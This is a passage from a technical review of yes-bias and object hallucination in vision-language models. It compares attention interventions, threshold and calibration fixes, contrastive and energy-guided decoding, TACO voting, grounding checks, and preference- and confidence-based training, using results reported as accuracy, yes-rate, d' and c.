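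Chan and colleagues instead propose that attention to the early tokens makes the model rely on a coarse summary of its input. Such a summary is often enough to recognize a landmark or a film poster in MME, but not to compare two nearly identical captions, and when it is not enough, the model defaults to yes. As evidence, they show that the internal representations of image and text became less similar after the intervention, as expected if the model were no longer blending the two. But image and text positions both take in information from the early tokens, so cutting off that shared source could make their representations less similar even if the proposed explanation is wrong.

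The POPE results support their account slightly more. The intervention raised accuracy on the adversarial questions from 82.2% to 85.1% and lowered it on the random ones from 90.4% to 88.7%. A higher threshold for answering yes would change accuracy in much the same way, but d' also rose a little, from 1.94 to 2.12 on the adversarial questions and from 2.61 to 2.70 on the random ones.

Other results suggest that the intervention changes the model's yes/no decision more than its understanding of the picture. On NaturalBench questions with the options A and B, accuracy barely moved, from 68.9% to 69.3%. In one example, the researchers asked the model whether a picture of a pizza topped with strawberries showed a normal scene, and why. The intervention changed the answer from yes to no, but the model called the topping atypical both with and without it.

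### Why the question mattered more than the image

In a second experiment, Chan and colleagues moved all the attention from one part of the input to a single other part. These are the results on HallusionBench:

| Attention moved | Yes-rate | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 89.8% | 9.8% |
| from early tokens to question | 39.1% | 23.3% |
| from early tokens to image | 65.8% | 15.1% |
| from question to image | 83.4% | 10.2% |
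| from question to early tokens | 84.1% | 10.0% |
| from image to question | 89.7% | 9.5% |
| from image to early tokens | 88.8% | 9.3% |

Removing all attention to the image in the last eight layers made almost no difference, probably because the question's positions already hold much of the visual information the model will use. Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their probes on text positions became more accurate after a single layer and stayed ahead of their probes on image positions in deeper layers. If so, extra attention to the question would give the model both the visual information and the exact wording, which matters when two captions differ by one word.

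Deleting the attention to the early tokens without redirecting it left the yes-rate at 89.3%, so the effect also depends on strengthening attention to the question and the image. The result for the question needs some caution because accuracy was 58.0%, and a model that always answered no would score 57.8% on this test.

The effect carries over only partly to other models. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which uses the same language model as LLaVA-1.5-7B, dividing the freed attention between image and question lowered the HallusionBench yes-rate from 87.2% to 61.5%. But accuracy on MME fell from 75.7% to 40.6%, worse than guessing, so the change did more than shift the model's threshold for answering yes. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the same intervention raised the yes-rate on three of five tests, including Winoground, from 74.4% to 79.3%. Giving the attention to only the image or only the question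 still worked on the two tests with reported results. On HallusionBench, either version raised accuracy from 50.9% to about 61%.

The accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B, a model from a different family, changed by less than half a point on every test. Chan and colleagues suggest that jointly training its image encoder and language model may have improved its use of attention. Attention to early tokens is therefore a well-supported explanation of yes-bias in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but not a general one.

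Anyone who suspects that the early tokens cause the preference for yes can start with a simpler test, which is to delete the system message and measure c again. On POPE's adversarial questions, the intervention lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes-rate from 57.9% to 45.5%. Jayakumar and Thilak measured 45.2% with a prompt that had no system message, though the match may be a coincidence.

### Too little attention to the image

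Many researchers instead think that models invent objects because they attend too little to the image. The strongest evidence is that corrections that increase attention to the image have reduced such errors in several studies. Shifting attention from early tokens to the image lowered the HallusionBench yes-rate by 24 points, which also fits this view.

Increasing attention to the image did much less on its own to reduce yes-bias. PAI, a published method, amplifies attention to the image and contrasts the result with the model's output when no image is given. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chan and colleagues measured a HallusionBench yes-rate of 90.2% with PAI and 89.8% without it. Liu and colleagues tested PAI at a weaker setting on POPE's adversarial questions and found similarly small changes in yes-rate, from 59.8% to 59.6% for MSCOCO and from 76.6% to 76.1% for GQA. Doubling image attention in selected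 attention heads, the units that compute attention weights, worked somewhat better, lowering the yes-rate on the adversarial MSCOCO questions from 57.9% to 54.5% and raising accuracy from 82.2% to 83.7%.

For 3,000 adversarial questions, Jayakumar and Thilak measured how much of LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention went from the last token of the prompt to the image, averaged over layers 14 to 20.

| Answer | Share of attention on the image |
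|---|---|
| Correct yes | 7.8% |
| Wrong yes | 8.3% |
| Correct no | 7.0% |
| Wrong no | 7.8% |

Image attention was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, averaging 8.0% against 7.4%. If too little attention caused the wrong yeses, we would expect the opposite. The difference is moderate, about half a standard deviation, and it does not show that attention causes errors, because hard questions may increase both attention and mistakes. The measurement covers different layers from those in which Chan and colleagues intervened, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

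More attention can help only if the model uses what it finds. In the beach photograph, more attention to the volleyball game could strengthen the wrong answer, because the picture does show volleyball. Fang and colleagues argue that a model also has to rule out misleading details. The stove and sink in a kitchen without a refrigerator could mislead a model in the same way.

### A test for each cause

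The tests below need matched positive and negative questions to distinguish changes in the model's ability (d') from changes in its threshold (c). The probe, attention and layer tests also require an open model.

| Suspected cause | Test to run | Result that supports the cause | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many yes answers in training | Fine-tune two copies on data that differ only in the share of noes | c differs between the copies, d' hardly does | Negative examples may also be harder or differently worded |
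| Learned links between objects | Cover or erase an object, and compare photographs from the training data with new ones | More false acceptances on the training photographs | Traces of the object, or a patch that suggests something is behind it |
| Habits learned from text | Ask without the picture, then with a written scene that omits the object | Questions that get a yes without the picture also get more false acceptances with it | Without any scene, the model has no reason to expect a particular object |
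| Evidence lost before the answer | Train a probe on the last position's internal state and compare its ROC curve with that of the logit gap | The probe's curve has a clearly larger area | The probe may learn something the model never uses |
| A change made by post-training | Swap layers between versions from before and after it | The preference for yes moves with certain layers | Layers from different versions may not work together |
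| Attention to tokens before the image | Delete the system message, then redistribute late-layer attention | c rises towards zero | The change may push the model towards no on every test |
| Too little attention to the image | Increase the weights on the image positions | d' rises and false acceptances fall | Misleading details also get more weight |
| Too little visual detail | Enlarge or crop the relevant part of the picture | d' rises | Cropping also removes the scene that made the object plausible |

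## Correcting the bias without retraining

Anyone who can read a model's logits can correct a bias toward yes by raising the threshold for answering yes. More elaborate methods change the picture or prompt, read the answer from a different layer, or ask the question several times, but several of these do little more than shift that threshold.

### Moving the threshold

A model answers yes when the gap g, the yes logit minus the no logit, is above 0. To find a better cut-off, a tester collects labeled questions like those the model will face, records g for each, and calculates the accuracy of every possible cut-off. The tester keeps the most accurate one and checks it on questions that weren't used to choose it. The logits must belong to tokens the model writes when it answers. A cut-off fitted to the two unused tokens in Jayakumar and Thilak's audit would correct the readout but not the model's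 answers.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, did the equivalent for LLaVA-1.5-7B by adding one constant to every gap. On 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO photographs, accuracy was 85.5% without a constant and peaked at 86.9% with a constant of +0.84. The best correction therefore made it easier to say yes. In their setup the model accepted only 5.7% of absent objects but missed 23% of present ones, so its criterion was about +0.43. A user who had read about yes-bias and subtracted a constant would probably have lowered accuracy. (The researchers chose and scored the constant on the same questions, but a single number can hardly overfit 9,000 of them.)

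A constant leaves the ROC curve as it was and only picks a different point on it.

The best cut-off for g depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a wrong yes is k times as bad as a wrong no, the model should answer yes only when P(yes) / (1 − P(yes)) exceeds k, or equivalently when g exceeds ln(k). For k = 4, the cut-off is 1.39, which corresponds to a P(yes) of 80%. This rule works only if P(yes) is well calibrated.

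### When the base rate changes

Suppose a tester has calibrated a model on questions of which half are positive, but only one in ten is positive in actual use. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of yes are the sum of two terms:

ln(P(evidence | yes) / P(evidence | no)) + ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the base rate. The first term depends on the picture and the question, and only the second changes with the base rate. The corrected gap is therefore

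g_new = g_old + ln(p_new / (1 − p_new)) − ln(p_old / (1 − p_old)).

If the share of questions whose correct answer is yes falls from 50% to 10%, the correction adds ln(1/9) − 0, or −2.20, to the gap between the yes and no logits. A yes answer with a gap of 1.5 and a probability of 82% then has a gap of −0.70 and a probability of 33%, so the answer becomes no.

The formula needs only an estimate of the new base rate, not new labels. But it assumes the questions are otherwise of the same kind. If the absent objects in use are more plausible than those in the calibration set, the first term changes too, and the tester needs new labeled examples.

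### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling, the most common remedy for overconfidence, divides all logits by a number T that the tester fits on labeled examples. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. Temperature scaling cannot correct a preference for yes, because if the yes logit is higher than the no logit, it stays higher when both are divided by the same positive number.

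| Correction | Gap | P(yes) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.60 | yes |
| temperature of 2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | yes |
| subtract 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.45 | no |

Logistic recalibration, also known as Platt scaling, does both jobs with a slope a and an offset b:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × g + b))).

A slope a below 1 reduces overconfidence, as a temperature above 1 does, and the offset b moves the cut-off from 0 to −b/a. The tester chooses the values of a and b that make the labeled answers most probable.

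The offset matters in the earlier example of errors that cancel out, where all 100 answers had 80% confidence but 70% of the yeses and 90% of the noes were right. Temperature scaling would change nothing there, because overall accuracy was also 80%. Logistic recalibration gives a slope of 1.10 and an offset of −0.67, which change the confidence to 70% for yeses and 90% for noes. These 100 answers stay the same, but a future yes with a gap below about 0.6 would become a no. The confidence also becomes more useful for finding errors. The AUROC was 0.5 when all the answers had the same confidence, and it rises to 0.66 after recalibration.

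That gain depends on recalibrating P(yes). Many studies instead recalibrate the confidence in whichever answer the model gave, which treats yes and no alike. Byun and colleagues did this for medical questions, where they had found every model overconfident. For closed questions, Platt scaling lowered the average ECE of stated confidence in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from 0.243 to 0.038. With equal numbers of answers in each group, the error fell only to 0.109. The AUROC did not change, because Platt scaling kept the answers in the same order.

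Dang and colleagues extended the logistic formula to several inputs, including token probability, stated confidence and the agreement between the two. They then shifted the offset until average confidence equaled overall accuracy. This method worked well on multiple-choice questions, but the shift would do nothing for the model with 70% and 90%, because its average confidence already matched its accuracy.

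### Estimating the offset from a blank picture

A tester without labels can try to measure the preference by asking the same question about a blank picture. If the gap for the blank picture is +0.8, the tester subtracts 0.8 from the gap for the real picture. This method, called contextual calibration, comes from work on text-only models. It assumes that the blank picture gives no evidence either way and that the model has the same preference when it receives a real picture.

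The first assumption is doubtful for questions about whether something is present. A gray image contains no refrigerator, so a model that answers no is right. Qwen3-VL-8B leaned strongly towards no when it received gray images instead of maps. Subtracting the resulting negative offset would have pushed the model towards yes, whatever its real bias was.

Leaving the picture out avoids this problem but may give an offset in the other direction, since LLaVA-1.5 often answered yes to the GQA questions without a picture. VDD, which Liu and colleagues describe in their work on energy-guided decoding, learns a transformation that makes the answers equally probable when there is no image. It still leaves the second assumption untested. A few dozen labeled questions would at least show whether the offset has the right sign.

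### Subtracting a distorted picture

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), a 2024 method that later studies often use for comparison, runs the model once on the real picture and once on a very noisy copy. The scores from the noisy copy should mostly reflect the influence of the model's biases, so subtracting them should remove that influence. At the usual strength, the corrected gap between the "yes" and "no" scores is twice the gap for the real picture minus the gap for the noisy one.

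Suppose the question about the missing refrigerator has a gap of +0.5 with the real kitchen image. If the gap is +2 with the noisy image, the result is 1 − 2 = −1, and the model correctly answers no. But if the noise makes the model more likely to answer no about any object and the gap is −3, the result is 1 + 3 = +4, and the model wrongly answers yes with 98% probability.

The second case is the usual one for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Bendre and colleagues found that VCD pushed 96.5% of 257 wrong "yes" answers further towards yes. The average push was 3.3 for wrong "yes" answers and 3.6 for correct ones, so the method barely distinguished between them. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, had already found that distorted pictures mostly produce "no" answers, which VCD then subtracts. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without VCD, with d' and c calculated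 from the published figures.

| POPE questions | Accuracy | Yes-rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | 87.1% → 88.6% | 39.2% → 46.4% | 2.75 → 2.46 | +0.66 → +0.19 |
| MSCOCO, adversarial | 83.6% → 81.9% | 42.6% → 53.1% | 2.05 → 1.84 | +0.31 → −0.12 |
| GQA, adversarial | 80.9% → 78.0% | 54.0% → 63.3% | 1.77 → 1.74 | −0.15 → −0.49 |

VCD helped where the model leaned strongly towards no and hurt where it already leaned towards yes. Yin and colleagues did as well with a crude rule, recording a yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no were close, which raised accuracy on the random MSCOCO questions to 89.6%. Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustment for each question with its average over all questions, and accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.5%, so the part of the adjustment that depended on the picture was lowering accuracy.

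Some of VCD's published gains come from its rule of discarding any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned 91.2% probability to "No" and 8.8% to "Yes" when asked about an absent cell phone. Random sampling would wrongly answer yes 8.8% of the time, but the rule removes "Yes", so the model answers as if it always picked the most likely token. On the adversarial GQA questions, sampling was 75.1% accurate, sampling with this rule alone 76.3%, and full VCD 76.4%. A fair test of any such method therefore compares it with a model that always picks the most likely token.

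Jayakumar and Thilak made that comparison for nine of their own corrections. Three were contrastive, and six were meant to tie answers more closely to the image. None beat the uncorrected LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial questions.

### Reading the answer from an earlier layer

Energy-guided decoding, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs no second picture. It applies the model's output layer to the internal state at every layer, which gives a full set of logits for each. It then calculates each layer's energy,

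E = −ln Σ exp(logit),

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary, and takes the answer from the layer with the lowest energy. The researchers interpret low energy as a sign of a reliable internal state. In practice the choice usually falls on the second-to-last layer, so the method mostly reads the answer one layer early.

Across three models and three collections of photographs, accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points, and the distance between the yes-rate and 50% shrank by 8.8 points. These are some of the results for LLaVA-1.5, again with d' and c calculated from the published figures:

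| POPE questions | Accuracy | Yes-rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | about 89% → 87.5% | 49.6% → 40.7% | 2.49 → 2.63 | +0.02 → +0.54 |
| MSCOCO, adversarial | 79.1% → 82.9% | 59.8% → 45.2% | 1.72 → 1.94 | −0.36 → +0.19 |
| GQA, random | 85.8% → 89.4% | 60.2% → 48.4% | 2.44 → 2.50 | −0.53 → +0.09 |
| GQA, adversarial | 69.4% → 79.6% | 76.6% → 58.1% | 1.57 → 1.73 | −0.97 → −0.30 |

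The criterion rose by 0.5 to 0.7 in every row, including the first, where there was no preference to correct and accuracy fell. Liu and colleagues report how far the yes-rate is from 50% but not in which direction, so a swing from one side to the other can look like an improvement. On the adversarial MSCOCO questions, for instance, the distance halved because the yes-rate went from 9.8 points above 50% to 4.8 points below it.

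Sensitivity (d') rose slightly in all four rows, which may be a real gain. But if the curve for positive questions is wider, d' rises and falls with the threshold even when the evidence stays the same. Both tables fit this pattern, since d' dropped when VCD lowered the threshold. Comparing full ROC curves for the last layer and the chosen one would show whether the gain is real. The attention redistribution that Chan and colleagues tested also worked mostly by raising the threshold.

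Both studies used LLaVA-1.5, but its uncorrected yes-rate on the adversarial MSCOCO questions was 59.8% for Liu and colleagues and 42.6% for Yin and colleagues. A method that pushes answers towards "no" is likely to help in the first setup and hurt in the second. Users therefore need to measure c with their own prompt and software before choosing a correction.

### Asking the same thing in several ways

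TACO comes from a different team, Liu and colleagues, who first released it in 2025. They published it at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. It has four steps:

1. A helper language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each about a single object, attribute or relation, and turns each claim into a yes/no question.
2. The helper rewords every question several times.
3. The vision-language model answers all the versions, and the majority answer wins.
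4. The helper rewrites the original answer to fit the results.

The confidence used in the third step has two forms. TACO-S uses the share of versions that got the majority answer. TACO-F adds up the token probabilities of the majority answers and divides by the total number of versions. If three of five versions get a yes, with probabilities of 90%, 60% and 60%, TACO-S gives 60% and TACO-F gives 210%/5, or 42%.

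A question such as "Is there a truck?" can't be split into simpler questions, so the method only rewords it and takes a majority vote of the answers. The researchers found that a model's answers to the different versions disagreed more often when the majority was wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning.

They measured the yes-bias on HallusionBench with the two figures that Guan and colleagues had used.

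| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B: yes-rate minus base rate | Wrong yeses among errors | CogVLM2: yes-rate minus base rate | Wrong yeses among errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | +12 points | 62% | +17 points | 68% |
| VCD | +14 points | 63% | +19 points | 70% |
| TACO-S | 0 points | 50% | −7 points | 41% |
| TACO-F | +2 points | 52% | −8 points | 40% |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the bias practically disappeared, but the model remained poor at the task. Its accuracy rose from 49.6% to at most 55.6%, still below the 57.8% it would get by always answering no. CogVLM2 overcorrected and ended up leaning towards no. Its accuracy rose from 53.1% to between 59.3% and 63.9%, depending on the helper and the type of confidence. Its d' rose from 0.24 to about 0.4, so it became somewhat better at telling true from false, as well as more reluctant to say yes.

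That reluctance hurt CogVLM2 on POPE, where the model already tended to answer no. With TACO-F and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the helper, its hit rate on the random questions fell from 81% to 73%, and its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 86.4%. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 79.6% to 84.8% on the adversarial questions, but the starting figure came from random sampling. Other studies that always took the most likely token measured about 83% to 84% for the same model, so TACO's gain over those results is only one or two points.

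Voting alone should not reduce a preference for yes that affects every version of a question. The most likely explanation is that the model happens to answer yes less often to the helper's wordings than to the original ones. If so, a different helper could shift the answers differently.

### Checking the answer against the picture

A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. Padhi, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding*, checked 75 medical cases by hand and found that LLaVA-Med was consistently wrong in 25. In one, it repeatedly named the lung and spinal cord in a brain scan. A second model, used to outline the named organ, found no lung in the image.

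Their method turns such checks into a confidence score. It samples 20 answers, calculates their agreement, and asks the second model how well the answers fit the picture. The final confidence is

agreement × (second model's confidence)^(1/T) + C,

with T and C fitted on a small labeled set. The second model can be a program that locates objects, one that scores how well a text matches an image, or another vision-language model that judges whether a statement is true.

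For LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA v2, one version of the agreement score had an ECE of 0.169. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.081, and the check by Llama 3.2 Vision reduced it to 0.045. On medical questions, the result depended heavily on the checker. With another agreement score, ECE was 0.222 after temperature scaling, compared with 0.008 when BiomedCLIP was the checker and 0.247 when a medical version of Qwen2-VL was.

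The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because temperature scaling has no equivalent of its constant C. LLaVA-Med got most of the medical questions wrong, so a formula that gave nearly every answer the same low confidence would also have a low ECE. Padhi and colleagues would need to test the constant without the second model to show how much the second model's check contributes. The fitted C was often 0.5 on VQA v2, so the formula can give a confidence above 1 when both models are confident.

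The check needs an adjustment for yes/no questions, because an answer such as "No, there is no dog" names no object for a program to outline. The second model should instead look for the object named in the question, and failure to find it should count in favor of no. If the second model is a vision-language model, it may also have a yes-bias and therefore confirm the errors it is supposed to catch.

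Byun and colleagues add a sign of hallucination to logistic recalibration instead. They sample ten answers about the original medical image and ten about a slightly altered copy, and combine the two sets into a score h that is high when the answer seems poorly supported by the image. With c for the model's confidence in its answer, the probability that the answer is right is

1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + b × h + d))).

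Because h adds information, two answers with the same original confidence can receive different corrected confidences, which is impossible with Platt scaling alone. Averaged over eight models, AUROC rose by 5.3 points overall and by 7.3 points on open questions. Results were mixed on closed questions, where the AUROC of the agreement between a model's answers rose from 0.551 to 0.639 for Qwen3-VL-8B but stayed at about 0.60 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

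The gap between the yes and no logits worked better than h on closed questions, raising AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.063 for InternVL3-8B. It also requires only one run of the model instead of 20. The method achieved most of its benefit with 10 to 25 labeled examples and gained little beyond 100 to 200. It does not change the answers, but a user could reverse any yes or no whose corrected confidence falls below 50%.

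### Adding a warning to the prompt

With a commercial model that returns only text, the easiest correction is to add an instruction such as "The question may mention things that are not in the picture", but its effect is hard to predict. Yin and colleagues tested the opposite instruction, "Answer Yes if possible", on three models. The yes-rate rose by 1.0 to 1.4 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B but by 7.0 to 10.3 points for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Unlike a logit threshold, which can be moved by exactly 0.6, an instruction can't be worded to produce a shift of a chosen size.

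A warning may also help the model tell whether an object is present, in addition to moving its threshold for answering yes. Guo and colleagues' instruction to check that the object was there raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's accuracy on pictures without the object far more than it lowered accuracy on pictures with it. If we treat every error as a wrong decision about whether the object was present, d', which measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of picture, rose from about 1.5 to 2.2. The instruction probably made the model use evidence that it otherwise ignored.

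When a question assumes that an object is in the image, a program can also check for the object first. Before passing on "Is the magazine in the upper or the lower half?", it asks the model "Is the magazine in the image?" and continues only after a yes. This would catch many of the errors in PVFH-Bench, where models often accepted a false premise about an object they had correctly called absent. The check requires one extra question, and the program can apply a fitted threshold to the first answer if logits are available.

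### What each correction requires

The last column of the table separates changes to the threshold from changes to discrimination, which is how well the system distinguishes positive from negative questions or right from wrong answers.

| Correction | Access to the model | Labeled examples | Extra cost per question | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold shift | yes and no logits | yes | none | threshold only |
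| Temperature scaling | logits | yes | none | confidence only |
| Logistic recalibration of P(yes) | yes and no logits | yes | none | threshold and confidence |
| Offset from a blank picture | yes and no logits | no | one run, or none with a fixed offset | threshold; discrimination too if the offset differs by question |
| VCD | logits, control of decoding | no | one run | mostly the threshold, towards yes in LLaVA-1.5 |
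| Energy-guided decoding | weights and internal states | no | very little | mostly the threshold, towards no in LLaVA-1.5 |
| TACO | text, or token probabilities for TACO-F | no | one answer per wording, plus the helper | threshold and some discrimination |
| Check by a second model | text | yes | 20 answers and their checks | confidence; possibly discrimination between right and wrong answers |
| Recalibration with a hallucination score | text | yes | 20 short answers | confidence; discrimination, mainly on open questions |
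| Warning in the prompt | text | no | a few words | threshold and possibly discrimination |

Many of these methods move the threshold, so combining them can easily overcorrect the bias. If a user fits a cut-off and later adds a warning to the prompt, the two together correct the same preference for yes twice. Users should fit the cut-off last, on the output of the complete system, and refit it whenever the prompt or the model changes.

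## Correcting the bias by training

Moving the threshold changes how readily a model answers yes, but not how well it distinguishes a kitchen with a refrigerator from one without. Training can improve both because it changes the model's weights, but it can also unintentionally damage other abilities. Developers have tried adding training questions whose correct answer is no, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and rewarding models for giving accurate confidence estimates.

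### Adding questions whose correct answer is no

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, built the LRV-Instruction dataset to supply the negative examples that early instruction sets lacked. GPT-4 wrote the dataset's 400,000 instructions and answers from text alone, mostly captions that people had written for separate regions of each photograph.

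The negative instructions mention something absent from the image, give an object in the image the wrong attributes, or change a fact. For example, GPT-4 turned the caption of a chart of COVID-19 cases in Japan into a question about influenza cases in France. The training answer was "No", followed by the correct description. Ten experts checked 500 examples from the whole dataset and found 85% of the answers acceptable, so the model was also trained on a fair number of bad answers.

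Liu and colleagues varied the ratio of positive to negative instructions in training and, based on the results, recommend equal numbers. With twice as many positives as negatives, the model got 95% of positive test questions right but fewer than 60% of negative ones. With equal numbers, it got 92% of the positives and at least 80% of the negatives right. With twice as many negatives as positives, it got 87% of the positives and fewer than 90% of the negatives right. A model trained only on negatives got 10% of the positives right.

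This experiment is close to a direct test of whether unbalanced training data causes yes-bias, and its results support that explanation. But the test questions came from the same pipeline as the training data, so the model may have partly learned how GPT-4 words misleading questions. People wrote the MME questions by hand, so results on MME are better evidence. The table shows two models before and after training on LRV-Instruction, with d' and c calculated from the published accuracies.

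| Model | Positive questions correct | Negative questions correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 53% → 58% | 54% → 68% | 0.18 → 0.67 | +0.01 → +0.13 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62% → 69% | 55% → 78% | 0.43 → 1.27 | −0.09 → +0.14 |

Both models improved on both kinds of question, which a shift in the threshold can't explain. Some of the gain may come from following instructions better, since the original models sometimes replied to a question with a long description.

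The bias toward yes remained on harder questions. On POPE's adversarial version, the retrained mPLUG-Owl had an accuracy of 65% and an F1 score of 73%. These figures imply that it still answered yes to about 65% of the questions about absent objects.

### Training on pairs of right and wrong answers

Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model only correct answers to imitate. Preference training adds a wrong answer to each question, and the model learns to favor the correct one. *VaPR* uses a common form of this called direct preference optimization. For each pair, let Δ be the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Training minimizes

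loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−α × (Δ_now − Δ_start)))),

where Δ_start comes from a frozen copy of the original model and α is a constant. The loss falls as the model favors the preferred answer more than it did at the start.

The 30,000 pairs come from LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. GPT-4o edited each correct answer to make it wrong, for example by changing "four" to "six" in "There are four planes visible in the image". For yes/no questions, it expanded the answer into a sentence and then wrote the opposite. The preferred answer might be "No, there are no people shown in the picture", and the rejected one would say that there are. The researchers selected equal numbers of questions whose correct answers were yes and no.

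The edits are small because, if rejected answers are usually longer, a model can lower its loss by preferring short answers without using the picture. The two answers in a pair differ in length by an average of 3 tokens, compared with 15 to 27 in four earlier datasets.

All six models that the researchers trained this way improved on NaturalBench, by 0.8 to 3.3 points. Changes on POPE ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.8. When the researchers fine-tuned the same models on the preferred answers alone, all six models' scores fell on both tests, so the gains depended on training with the rejected answers as well.

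Some of these models overcorrected, going from favoring yes on NaturalBench to favoring no. The shift was clearest in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

Balancing the pairs doesn't prevent this. Suppose training moves every yes/no question by the same amount b towards no. The shift helps the half of the pairs where no is correct and hurts the other half equally, so the average loss is

½ × ln(1 + exp(−α × b)) + ½ × ln(1 + exp(α × b)).

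The loss on balanced pairs is smallest when b is 0, even if the original model strongly preferred yes, because the loss measures only the change from that model. Training on balanced pairs therefore doesn't directly reward correcting a general preference. The shift towards no must have been a side effect, perhaps because the models improved faster on pairs where yes was correct, which left more to gain from saying no.

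### How hard negatives made the bias worse

A "hard negative" in this kind of training is a plausible wrong answer, not a question whose correct answer is no. The difference mattered in Chodavarapu's study, which used a training set of 1,996 multiple-choice questions, such as "Where is the person relative to the car?", each with one correct answer and two hard negatives. The training loss rewarded the model for making the correct answer likely, for scoring it at least 0.5 above each wrong answer, and for ranking it first.

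Here are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 444 of POPE's adversarial questions. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures. The rows for the full losses average three training runs, and the last row reports a single run.

| Training | Accuracy | Yes-rate | Hit rate | False-acceptance rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 43.0% | 74.8% | 11.3% | 1.88 | +0.27 |
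| Original loss | 61.0% | 86.3% | 97.3% | 75.3% | 1.24 | −1.31 |
| Corrected loss | 77.0% | 61.7% | 88.7% | 34.7% | 1.60 | −0.41 |
| Corrected loss, correct answers only | 77.3% | 58.8% | 86.0% | 31.6% | 1.56 | −0.30 |

Because of a programming error, the original loss averaged over every position in the input, including the 576 placeholders that reserve space for the image. If the question and answer take up 20 tokens, the placeholders are 576 of 596 positions, or about 97%, which matches the share Chodavarapu measured. Most of the training therefore went into predicting placeholders, which are the same whichever answer follows. As a result, the scores of correct and wrong answers differed by only 0.004 on average, far below the target of 0.5, and the model learned almost nothing about which answer was right.

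The corrected loss scores only the answer tokens, and the average difference rose to 0.83. Yet the model still developed a preference for yes that it hadn't had before. Training on the correct answers alone had nearly the same effect, so the wrong answers were not the cause. A likely reason is that every training question was about objects in the picture, so the model practiced telling left from right but never had to say that something was absent. Chodavarapu did not test this explanation, which would require adding questions about absent objects and repeating the training.

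The same shift looked like an improvement on POPE's random version. The untrained model leaned strongly towards no on this version, answering yes to 38.1% of questions. Training with the corrected loss raised the yes-rate to 49.4% and accuracy from 86.7% to 89.3%. A developer who ran only the random version would have concluded that the training had removed a bias.

After training on all question types or only on the non-spatial ones, LLaVA-1.5-7B showed a similar preference on true/false statements about spatial relations. It answered "true" at least 92% of the time, whichever option came first, although only about half of the statements were true.

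### Replacing the picture with a gray image

Higher accuracy after training may come from better use of the picture or from better guessing based on the question. To separate the two, Chodavarapu tested the models on held-out questions from the same benchmark, once with the picture and once with a plain gray image. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| Model | With the picture | With a gray image | Contribution of the picture |
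|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.5% → 51.1% | 39.2% → 44.6% | 9.3 → 6.5 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.0% → 59.8% | 39.0% → 42.6% | 14.0 → 17.2 points |
| Idefics2-8B | 52.2% → 52.6% | 45.9% → 48.8% | 6.3 → 3.8 points |

Training improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's score more when a gray image replaced the picture than when the model saw the picture itself. On spatial questions, seeing the picture added 8.8 points before training and nothing afterwards. The model's higher score therefore came from patterns in the wording of the questions and answers. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, however, did learn to use the picture better. If the models had been tested only with the real pictures, both would have seemed to benefit in the same way.

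The gray-image test did not include POPE, so it can't show whether the extra yes answers there also came from the text. The test can also mislead for some kinds of question, such as counting. When Chodavarapu gave untrained models counting questions from another benchmark with blank images in place of the pictures, they answered "0" to between 32% and 99% of the questions. That answer is sensible for a blank image but was almost never correct for the original picture, so accuracy without the picture did not measure how well the models could guess.

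That other benchmark, CV-Bench, has its own photographs and question writers, so it tests whether the training carries over. Accuracy on its spatial questions rose by 3.2 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 23.1 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 6.0 for Idefics2-8B. These figures average over both orders of the two answer options. In the benchmark's original order alone, Idefics2-8B gained only 0.8 points, because the untrained model already favored the option that was more often correct. Most of the improvement required spatial training questions. Little of it carried over to true/false statements, where training on spatial questions alone raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy by about 3 points and did not change the other two models' accuracy.

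### Rewarding accurate confidence

The methods above train the answer. *VL-Calibration* (2026) also trains the confidence that a model states. The model first describes the picture, then reasons about it, then answers, and finally gives one score for how sure it is of what it saw and another for its reasoning. If v and r are the two scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the confidence in the answer is their harmonic mean,

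confidence = 2 × v × r / (v + r).

The combined confidence stays low if either score is low. If a model's confidence is 1 in its reasoning (r) but only 0.2 in its visual perception (v), the combined confidence is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6.

Training uses reinforcement learning on 12,000 visual reasoning problems with known answers. The reward for a response is

correct − 2 × (confidence − correct)² − 0.4 × (v − s)²,

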